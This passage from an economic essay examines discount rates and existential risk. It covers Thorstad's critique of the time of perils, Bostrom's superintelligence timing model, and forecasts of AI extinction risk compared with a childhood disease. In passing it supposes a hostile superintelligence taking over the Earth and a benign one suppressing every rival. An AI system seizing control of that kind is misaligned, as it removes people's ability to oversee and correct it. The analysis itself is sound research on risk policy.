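*Gain in centuries of human life at their present value, from High risk, low reward.*

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, the person has good reason to spend heavily on safety. If it will last a year, survival is nearly hopeless, and the money would do more good by making the remaining days pleasant, because reducing one day's risk is of little use when hundreds of equally dangerous days follow. A long dangerous period takes less away from the value of reducing risk now if the starting risk is lower. In an example from Sittler, the risk is 10 per cent per century for a thousand years and 0.1 per cent afterwards. Halving this century's risk then adds about 20 centuries to humanity's expected survival, compared with half a century under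 constant risk.

### Reasons to expect the hazard to fall, or not to

Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would make prevention extremely valuable, but he examines three arguments for expecting one and finds them weak.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they do not explain how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He gives the example of international unity, where a government that represents 5 per cent of the world's population would have 20 times as many people to protect if it cared about everyone. For India and China, which each have more than 15 per cent, the figure is less than seven. Unity might therefore make large countries take extinction up to about 20 times as seriously, which is a large improvement but much less than the hypothesis requires. A more patient government might also lose the support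 of less patient voters.

Spreading to other planets might also reduce the risk. It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would protect people from a hostile superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth, or from a lethal pathogen, since anyone able to release one here might also be able to send it there. Settlements around distant stars would be better protected, but they are probably many centuries away.

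The third argument, from economics, is Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that extinction risk could follow the same path as pollution. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to pay for cleaner air, a pattern called an environmental Kuznets curve. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects, however, that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of danger, whereas the main threats come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also direct one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay.

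*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), a later version of that work, answers the objection about technology. In its new model, better technology directly raises the hazard, and society can lower it by giving up some consumption. As people get richer, they lose less by giving up a pound and have more to lose by dying, so they buy more safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer, the best policy eventually reduces the hazard even though technology keeps pushing it up, and this can happen at any discount rate.

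The hazard must also fall quickly enough that its sum over all future years is finite. The chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is e raised to minus that sum. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by 2 per cent of its current value each year, the sum is 0.5 and the chance is 61 per cent. If the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, the sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain even though the yearly risk approaches zero.

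The new model shows that a time of perils is possible without assuming that technology becomes safer by itself. But governments may not choose the policies this requires, and Thorstad's objection about countries leaving the cost to others still applies. In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) emphasise that stopping technological development would not be safe either, because existing dangerous technologies would remain.

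Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism* (Rendall 2024), a reply to Thorstad, gives it considerable weight. A benign superintelligent system with a permanent advantage over its rivals might suppress every other threat. Rendall adds that the arrival of superintelligence may itself be a one-time danger. With a one-time risk of 10 per cent, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving this threat for ten centuries, compared with 35 per cent if the same risk returned every century.

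There are also reasons to think the hazard will never fall close to zero. Knowledge of how to build a dangerous weapon does not disappear after a treaty, new technologies keep creating new threats, and falling costs put old ones within reach of more people. Sittler uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of an urn from which humanity keeps drawing inventions, any of which might be fatal. If the urn never empties, every draw may carry some risk. Even if the risk were only one in a million per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion years.

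If the urn empties, humanity might have discovered every important technology and survived them all. But if 500 technologies each carried an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all would be only about 0.7 per cent. Sittler contrasts this with a world in which a few causes, such as major wars and pandemics, account for most of the danger. People who survived a thousand centuries in that world would have strong evidence that those causes were under control.

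A permanent hazard above zero makes the expected future finite, but its length depends on the long-run rate. In the earlier table, a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year gives about 9,100 years, and a rate of 1 in a million gives about 900,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes carry a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000. To reach the longer figure, humanity would have to reduce man-made risk to about that upper bound on natural risk or lower. That forecast is hard to justify, and Thorstad is right that general hopes for wisdom or prosperity are not enough to establish it.

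### Uncertainty about the hazard

Nobody knows the long-run hazard, and a single estimate hides the possibilities that matter most. Stern used 0.1 per cent a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely, the expected length of the future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. Using the average hazard of 0.055 per cent would give only about 1,800 years. As in Weitzman's averaging of discount factors, the lowest plausible rate contributes most of the total.

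Rendall argues that this raises the value of reducing any particular risk. It does if the programme removes the same number of percentage points of risk under both estimates. But if it removes a fraction f of this century's risk, and the hazard is constant, its value is fv under both Stern's estimate and Ng's, so the average is also fv. Uncertainty about the level of a constant hazard therefore doesn't change Thorstad's result.

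Uncertainty about whether the hazard will fall undermines the result. In the earlier table, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 10 years if the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent and 9,500 years if it drops to one in a million. Someone who gives the second forecast a 1 in 1,000 chance should expect a gain of about 19 years, nearly twice the gain under constant risk. Rendall suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. At 5 per cent, the expected gain is about 480 years.

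*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that the value of prevention stays small only if one is nearly certain that the risk will never become negligible. Thorstad's criticisms give good reasons to doubt a time of perils, but they do not justify odds of 1,000 to 1 against it.

Long survival would also be evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose the yearly hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent. If people are still around in five centuries, the probability that it is 0.01 per cent will have risen to about 99 per cent. Their best estimate of the hazard will have fallen from about 0.5 to below 0.02 per cent, even though the true hazard never changed.

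This reply makes most of the expected value depend on a forecast that may be improbable and that nobody can test soon. The problem becomes severe if the later hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. A comment in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum discussion of models like these, compares the case to the St Petersburg game, a gamble in which every prize is finite but the average prize is infinite. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the future will last 1,000 years on average, a one-quarter chance of 2,000, a one-eighth chance of 4,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 500 years to the expected total, which therefore has no limit. A time horizon or a small δ would make the total finite, but its size would then depend on the analyst's choice of horizon or δ.

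### Catastrophes with survivors

Rendall's last reply to Thorstad is that only extinction justifies an extinction discount. A nuclear war could kill most people and leave survivors whose descendants live for many thousands of years. Published risk estimates often cover more than extinction. Ord's one-in-six estimate, for example, is for an existential catastrophe, which could include a permanent dictatorship in which people go on living.

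If that risk recurred every century, the expected future would be about 550 years if all of it were extinction risk, and about 1,150 years if half of it were. In the second case, an analyst who used the whole estimate as a discount rate for life-years would mistakenly cut the expected future roughly in half.

Correcting the mistake does not change the value of a programme that removes a tenth of every existential risk. The programme removes only half as much extinction risk as the analyst thought, but the future it protects is longer. These effects cancel, so the programme is still worth a tenth of a century of life-years.

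The correction matters more for policies that affect how later people live. Greenhouse gases, Rendall's example, may harm people for thousands of years, and a longer expected future means more people will be harmed. A catastrophe that leaves survivors can also reduce the number of life-years lived in every later century if the population never recovers, as in some of Alexandrie and Eden's models. Preventing it might then be almost as valuable as preventing extinction, and the extinction hazard would reduce both values equally.

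### Comparisons that do not depend on the discount rate

Equal reductions of this kind make some choices independent of the discount rate. Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* starts from Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, a paper on how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the economic benefits of AI. Ord noticed that the rate of pure time preference cancels out of Jones's main model, and he looked for the widest class of choices in which this happens.

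He writes the value of the future as

V = ∫ S(t) d(t) n(t) u(t) dt

where S(t) is the chance that humanity survives until time t, d(t) is the weight that pure time preference leaves on that date, n(t) is the population and u(t) is the well-being of a typical person. Suppose a technology would multiply everyone's well-being by k from now on, but humanity has only a probability s of surviving its development. Going ahead is worth skV, and abandoning the technology is worth V. The two are equal when

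s = 1/k

A technology that doubles well-being is therefore worth at most a 50 per cent risk of extinction. This limit holds for any discount rate, constant or declining, as long as V is finite. It also holds for any future population and any pattern of later extinction risk, provided the choice does not alter them. The formula still works if only people alive today count, because n(t) can be the number of them still alive at time t.

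Ord finds it disconcerting that, if a technology made life ten times better, the rule would make a 90 per cent risk of extinction acceptable. He points out that the rule compares developing the technology with never having it. If a slower or more careful approach could bring most of the benefit at a much lower risk, accepting the 90 per cent risk would be a terrible choice.

The rule concerns well-being, so it does not apply to a plain count of life-years, in which a better life counts the same as a worse one. But the same cancellation works for life-years when comparing two programmes that both reduce this year's extinction risk. If one removes twice as much risk as the other, it saves twice as many life-years under every discount rate, hazard and horizon. A government with a fixed budget for preventing extinction could therefore rank such programmes without agreeing on how to value the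 future.

The cancellation fails when the options affect different periods, as when a government chooses between preventing extinction and treating this year's patients. It also fails when reducing the risk takes time. Suppose a technology would double well-being but carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and delaying it would lower that risk to 9 per cent. With a constant population, a delay of up to about two and a half years is worth accepting if pure time preference and the later hazard add up to 1 per cent a year. The limit rises to about 25 years if they add up to 0.1 per cent a year.

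## Bostrom's timing model: discounting the years that AI might add

Delaying an AI system to make it safer can also lead to deaths, if the system would have cured diseases that kill people during the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs these deaths against the added safety. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might save many of them, or it might kill everyone. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People gain safety by waiting in his model, rather than by spending money as in Jones's. Both models count only people now alive.

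### Now or never

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of immediately killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent.

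Discounting lowers this limit a long way. Bostrom treats each life expectancy as a constant yearly death rate, m₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 with it. At a rate of pure time preference δ (he writes ρ), an ordinary remaining life is worth 1/(m₀ + δ) discounted years, and a life after a successful launch is worth 1/(m₁ + δ). Launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below

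(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ)

| δ | Years left without superintelligence | Years left after a successful launch | Highest worthwhile risk | Highest risk if AI adds only 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 21% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% | 15% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 11% |

*Discounted years per person, calculated from Bostrom's inputs.*

As in the earlier counts of present lives, discounting at 3 per cent roughly halves the value of an ordinary remaining life, but it divides the value of the 1,400-year life by 43. For an impatient person, discounting therefore reduces the potential gain from the surgery much more than the potential loss.

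### How long to wait

Bostrom next supposes that the launch can be delayed and that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative gain of 2.5 per cent. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year in his model, so the people alive at the start gain almost nothing by waiting.

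His formulas imply a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ + λ)

where λ is the rate at which research reduces the risk, about 0.105 for a fall of a tenth a year. With no progress λ is zero, and the rule becomes the now-or-never limit. At a λ of 0.105, people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent if they do not discount, and 15.1 per cent if they discount at 3 per cent.

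Discounting favours waiting because a failed launch destroys the ordinary years that people would have lived in the meantime. Without discounting, one such year is worth a 1,400th of the life that a successful launch offers. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it is worth about a 33rd, so losing it matters more. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delays.

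| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk: no discount | 20% risk: 3% | 50% risk: no discount | 50% risk: 3% | 80% risk: no discount | 80% risk: 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | Never | At once | Never |
| 0.1% | At once | At once | At once | 142 years | At once | 612 years |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 29 years | 14 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
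| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

*Best delay before launch, by initial risk and discount rate.*

The discount rate matters most when the risk is high and research is slow. It makes almost no difference when research halves the risk every year. The longest delays amount to refusals to launch, since nobody alive today will live another 142 years. They appear in the table because the model assumes a constant death rate, which implies that a few people live that long.

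The constant death rate also causes a more serious problem, which is that the model overstates the loss from a short delay about threefold. A rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or 0.8 per cent of the population. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent and no discounting, the best delay at a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer is a little lower, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but it is still far longer than 8 months.

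In Bostrom's later models, safety research speeds up once researchers have a capable system to study. With a 20 per cent risk at that point and a 3 per cent discount rate, the best pause is 1.3 years. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the technology quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely. These models still use the high death rate, so their pauses are probably too short as well.

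### When discounting favours an earlier launch

In the model so far, a year of life is equally good before and after the launch, so someone who survives the wait loses nothing by it. If superintelligence would make life twice as good, each year of waiting is half as good as it would have been after a launch. That loss comes immediately, so someone who discounts the future more heavily gives it more weight relative to the centuries that follow.

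| Life after launch | No discount | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |

*Best delay when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. The undiscounted figure in the second row is calculated from Bostrom's formula.*

Bostrom notes this reversal but does not say exactly where it happens. His formulas imply that a higher discount rate shortens the delay if life after the launch is more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/λ times as good as now. That threshold is a 23 per cent improvement when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and about 3.4 times as good as now when it falls by only 1 per cent a year.

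The reversal affects only the choice of date. In the now-or-never choice, a higher discount rate always lowers the tolerable risk, even if life would be twice as good. In that case, the tolerable risk falls from 99 per cent with no discounting to 72 per cent at a 3 per cent rate.

### Doubts about the extra years

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary and could as well have been a million. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. For anyone who discounts future years, a life longer than 1,400 years hardly changes the result. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a million-year life raises the tolerable risk only from 44 to 45 per cent. Assuming a much shorter extension changes it more, as the last column of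 the first table shows.

Another reader asked why everyone should expect to receive the treatment. If only a tenth of people received it, the now-or-never limit would drop from 97 to 77 per cent without discounting, and from 44 to 7 per cent at a 3 per cent discount rate. This objection is stronger than the one about 1,400 years, because it greatly reduces the tolerable risk for anyone who discounts.

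Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom tests the effect of this by supposing that the annual death rate falls to one in 1,400 before superintelligence is launched. In one of his scenarios, if the risk is 80 per cent when a capable system first exists, the best pause rises from 6 years to 18 at a 3 per cent discount rate, and to 34 at 1.5 per cent. A critic objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Replying to another reader, Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far.

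### Whose interests, and whose decision

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that, besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay, but concern for ageing parents favours speed. He left the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis of extinction risk. He also said that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete view, but that it may deserve a voice in a "moral parliament" of different theories.

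Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further, arguing that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served all possible future people. Government budgets may fit that description, but as Habryka pointed out, giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

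One reader calculated how much a modest concern for future generations could delay the launch of AI. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date for present people is 8 months away and gives them 1,120 expected years of life. If they gave up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 per cent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also suspects that Bostrom can retreat to his narrow assumptions whenever someone challenges the case for speed. When Kulveit raised a similar point about the patient's right to decide, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision.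 This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question about who may act on it.

The model gives a reason to ask people, since their interests differ and an average over the whole population hides those differences. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Without discounting, the now-or-never limit is 99 per cent for someone with 10 years left to live and 96 per cent for someone with 60. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the limits are 76 and 34 per cent.

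### If future generations count

Bostrom planned a second analysis that would include people not yet born, but set it aside and said he might never write it. His conclusion departs less from his earlier work than Häggström suggests. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of his 2014 book, already includes the point that faster development is better for people alive today, who may otherwise die before the technology arrives.

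Once the valuation includes later generations, longer lives do not raise the total number of life-years in a constant population. One person who lives 1,400 years contributes as many life-years as 35 people who live 40 years each, one after another. Superintelligence then adds life-years only if it lowers the later extinction hazard or allows a larger population.

The same rule still gives the best launch date when the extinction hazards before and after launch replace the two death rates. Suppose that the extinction hazard from all other causes is 0.1 per cent a year and that superintelligence would cut it to 0.01 per cent.

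| Whose life-years count | Life after launch | Best delay, no discount | Best delay at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | As good as now | 9 years | 11 years |
| People now alive | Twice as good | 9 years | 7 years |
| All generations | As good as now | 39 years | 41 years |
| All generations | Twice as good | 38 years | 14 years |

*Calculated for an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth a year. The first two rows use Bostrom's death rates.*

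Someone who counts all generations without discounting should wait about four times as long as Bostrom's model recommends, until the risk is below 1 per cent. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) similarly weighs the danger of launching AGI against the background danger of waiting. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warns that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept a higher risk.

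When only life-years are counted, the discount rate barely affects the launch date. If superintelligence would make life twice as good, a 3 per cent discount rate brings the launch forward by 24 years, because the improvement comes soon and most of the people whom extinction would prevent from being born would live much later. A doubling of the population after the launch would have the same effect. If superintelligence would change neither the later hazard nor the population size, counting only life-years would give no reason ever to accept the risk.

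## AI extinction risk against a childhood disease under each rule

The following example shows how much the choice of rule can change a ranking. Suppose a disease kills 600,000 children a year who would each have lived another 65 years, and advanced AI could kill all 8 billion people this year, when they have 40 years left on average. The example uses round numbers for illustration and does not come from a published study.

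### The break-even table

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, each child who dies loses 28.6 life-years, like the five-year-old in the earlier example, so the disease destroys 17.2 million a year. If only present lives count, extinction destroys

8 billion × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 40))/0.03 = 186 billion

Dividing 17.2 million by 186 billion gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 10,900. If the risk this year is higher than that, extinction has the larger expected burden.

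At Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent, with all later generations included, each child loses 62.9 discounted life-years, for a disease total of 37.8 million. Extinction destroys 8 billion × 1/0.001, or 8 trillion life-years. The break-even probability drops to 1 in 212,000.

| What counts | Disease, life-years | Extinction, life-years | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives, undiscounted | 39 million | 320 billion | 1 in 8,200 |
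| Present lives, 3% | 17.2 million | 186 billion | 1 in 10,900 |
| All generations, 3% | 17.2 million | 267 billion | 1 in 15,500 |
| 100-year horizon, undiscounted | 39 million | 800 billion | 1 in 20,500 |
| All generations, 1.5% | 24.9 million | 533 billion | 1 in 21,400 |
| All generations, 0.1% (Stern) | 37.8 million | 8 trillion | 1 in 212,000 |
| A million years, undiscounted | 39 million | 8 quadrillion | 1 in 205 million |

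*Illustrative calculation. Each row discounts the disease and extinction at the same rate.*

The first five break-even probabilities lie within a factor of 2.6 of each other, while the last is 25,000 times lower than the first. The reason is easiest to see with an unlimited horizon and a combined rate r, where the break-even probability simplifies to

(600,000/8 billion) × (1 − e^(−65r))

The fraction on the left is the share of the world's population that the disease kills in a year, 1 in 13,333. The expression on the right is the share of humanity's discounted future that falls within the next 65 years, which is how much longer the children would have lived. At a discount rate of 3 per cent that share is 86 per cent, so the loss per person from extinction is only slightly larger than the loss from a child's early death. At 0.1 per cent the share is 6 per cent.

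Rates above 3 per cent therefore make little difference. At Circular A-4's 7 per cent rate, the break-even probability is 1 in 13,500, and even an infinite rate would raise it only to 1 in 13,333.

The calculation ignores illness, which would add to the disease's burden, and treats all years of life as equally good. It also assumes everyone has 40 years left to live. If half the population had 10 years left and half had 70, the break-even probability for present lives at a 3 per cent discount rate would be 1 in 8,800. The calculation leaves out the children's descendants too. If the children's deaths made the population permanently smaller, the break-even probability with all generations counted would be 1 in 13,333 at every discount rate. It compares one year's deaths with one year's risk, so it does not apply to a programme that would eradicate the disease.

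### Estimates of the risk from AI

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe cover a decade or a century. If the probability of catastrophe over t years is p, and the risk is constant over that period, the yearly risk is −ln(1 − p)/t. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent over a century becomes about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 in 950.

As Shulman and Thornley explain, Ord multiplied a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe. People might survive some of those catastrophes, but even if only an eighth of Ord's risk is extinction, the expected burden of extinction is larger than the disease's under every rule in the table.

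The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Hadshar reports that the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

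Spread evenly over 78 years, those medians are yearly risks of 1 in 2,600 for the specialists and 1 in 20,500 for the superforecasters. On the specialists' figure, extinction is a larger burden than the disease under every rule. On the superforecasters' figure, it is larger when all generations count and the discount rate is 1.5 per cent or less, but not at 3 per cent or when only present lives count. The superforecasters' figure makes the two burdens almost exactly equal over an undiscounted 100-year horizon.

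Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Later events count somewhat against the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For instance, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3 per cent likely and specialists 8.6 per cent. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants held no distinctive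 view about extinction.

The mistake about AI progress still matters because the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. In a follow-up survey, their median rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. A 1 per cent risk by 2100 averages 1 in 7,800 a year, which is just enough to outrank the disease under every rule. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that superforecasters put the chance of AGI at 80 per cent, with 2047 as the median year. The 1 per cent estimate is therefore probably the better guide to what superforecasters would say now.

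Someone who doesn't know which group to trust should average the groups' probabilities. Equal weights give a yearly risk of 1 in 4,600. The average stays above every break-even probability as long as the specialists get at least a little over a fifth of the weight.

### Surveys and newer forecasts

Jones cites an October 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It asked about extinction or a similarly bad outcome in four ways, and only one wording produced the higher median of 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A 5 per cent risk over a century is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 in 1,950.

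The average answer was higher than the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 16.2 per cent for one version. Anyone who gives each researcher equal weight should use the average, because an expected burden depends on all the probabilities, not just the middle one.

One criticism of the survey is Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Shulman and Thornley also mention a complaint that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on researchers' answers in an earlier survey. But the ranking would not change under any rule in the table unless the 5 per cent were more than four times too high. Part of such an overestimate could come from the survey question, which also covers permanent disempowerment.

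Prominent individuals often give higher numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton and 20 per cent for Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, but warns that many such estimates have no time frame and that people define "doom" differently. An estimate without a time frame can't be converted into a yearly risk. That matters less for this comparison, because a 10 per cent risk of extinction would have to be spread over more than 860 years to fall below 1 in 8,200 a year.

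*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question the researchers answered. The median was 10 per cent, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The narrow range is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the models learned from much of the same human writing.

In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10 per cent, which is more than 1 in 95 a year. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures are not based on data. She is right that nobody can derive them from past extinctions, but ranking requires only judging whether the risk is above or below the break-even probability, and a lack of data does not show that it is below 1 in 8,200. Shendruk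 also restates the forecast as a chance "by 2030", which would raise the yearly risk from about 1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the newest expert panel estimated in May and June 2026 the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI remains a capable assistant, the experts' median forecast is 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

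Counting only people alive today, a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of humanity has a tenth of the burden of extinction. Without discounting, its expected burden therefore equals the disease's at a probability of 1 in 820 a year. The forecast for rapid AI progress averages about 1 in 460 a year until 2030, so AI could be the larger burden in that case even if it never threatened extinction. The forecast for slow progress averages 1 in 5,700, which is too low to outrank the disease.

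| Estimate of extinction or existential risk | Average yearly risk | Rules under which it outranks the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher, over 10% in ten years | over 1 in 95 | All |
| Ord, 10% in a century | 1 in 950 | All |
| AI researchers in 2023, 5% in a century | 1 in 1,950 | All |
| Tournament specialists, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | All |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 1.5%, 0.1% and a million years; equal at a 100-year horizon |
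| Top-scoring superforecasters, 0.088% by 2100 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.1% and a million years |
| Fodor, 0.0005% by 2120 | 1 in 20 million | A million years only |

*Yearly risks assume a constant danger. The top-scoring superforecasters are the fifth who best predicted other participants' answers. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate beside the tournament's.*

### When in the century the risk falls

Assuming a constant yearly risk is convenient but probably wrong. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away. Tournament participants estimated the risk for three dates, and the differences between their estimates give a rough yearly risk for each period.

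| Period | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 14,300 |

*Calculated from the median forecasts that Hadshar reports.*

For the years before 2030, even the specialists' estimate of AI extinction risk is too low to outrank the disease under any of the first five rules. AI risk ranks higher only with Stern's 0.1 per cent rate or a million-year horizon. From 2031 it ranks higher under every rule, so the ranking based on the specialists' estimate depends on which year's burden is used.

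These forecasts were made in 2022, before participants had seen how fast AI would improve. The 2026 panel's rapid-progress scenario suggests a higher near-term risk, with a yearly chance of catastrophe before 2030 about five times what the tournament's specialists expected. Its chance by 2100 is slightly lower than theirs, at 10 per cent compared with 12 per cent.

### What $1 billion can buy

A large burden is a reason to spend money only if the spending reduces it. If saving a child's life costs $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 children, a third of the year's deaths. To do as much good, $1 billion spent on preventing extinction has to lower the probability of extinction by a third of the break-even figure.

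In Shulman and Thornley's analysis, spending $400 billion lowers the combined risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, an average of 2.5 to 12.5 in a million per $1 billion. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk from AI alone by about 0.12 in a million.

| What counts | Cut needed per $1 billion, in a million | Shulman and Thornley, 2.5 to 12.5 | Jones, 0.12 |
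|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives, undiscounted | 41 | Too small | Too small |
| Present lives, 3% | 31 | Too small | Too small |
| All generations, 3% | 21 | Too small | Too small |
| 100-year horizon, undiscounted | 16 | Too small | Too small |
| All generations, 1.5% | 16 | Too small | Too small |
| All generations, 0.1% (Stern) | 1.6 | Large enough | Too small |
| A million years, undiscounted | 0.0016 | Large enough | Large enough |

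*Treats every global catastrophe as extinction, which favours Shulman and Thornley's programme.*

Most of the probability estimates in the earlier table are high enough for extinction to outrank the disease under every rule. But these estimates of what money can achieve fall between the strictest and the most generous requirements, so the ranking depends on the rule. If all generations count, Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure puts reducing extinction risk ahead of saving children only if the combined rate of pure time preference and background hazard is below 0.16 per cent a year. With their higher figure, the rate must be below about 1.1 per cent. With Jones's figure, it must be below 0.0074 per cent, which requires that humanity can expect to last at least 14,000 years if it survives AI.

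A rate that low is hard to combine with a high permanent risk. Someone who expects Ord's 0.1 per cent a year to continue for ever can use no rate lower than Stern's, and even at that rate Jones's first $1 billion does too little. The million-year row suits only people who expect the danger to pass, as in a time of perils.

A higher probability of catastrophe does not necessarily justify spending more to reduce it. If the risk in Jones's model were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the first $1 billion would reduce it by 1.2 in a million, still less than Stern's row requires. Superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, yet they gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among the risks. Hadshar suggests that they may have considered AI risk underfunded, and adds that the size of a risk is irrelevant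 to spending if nothing can reduce it.

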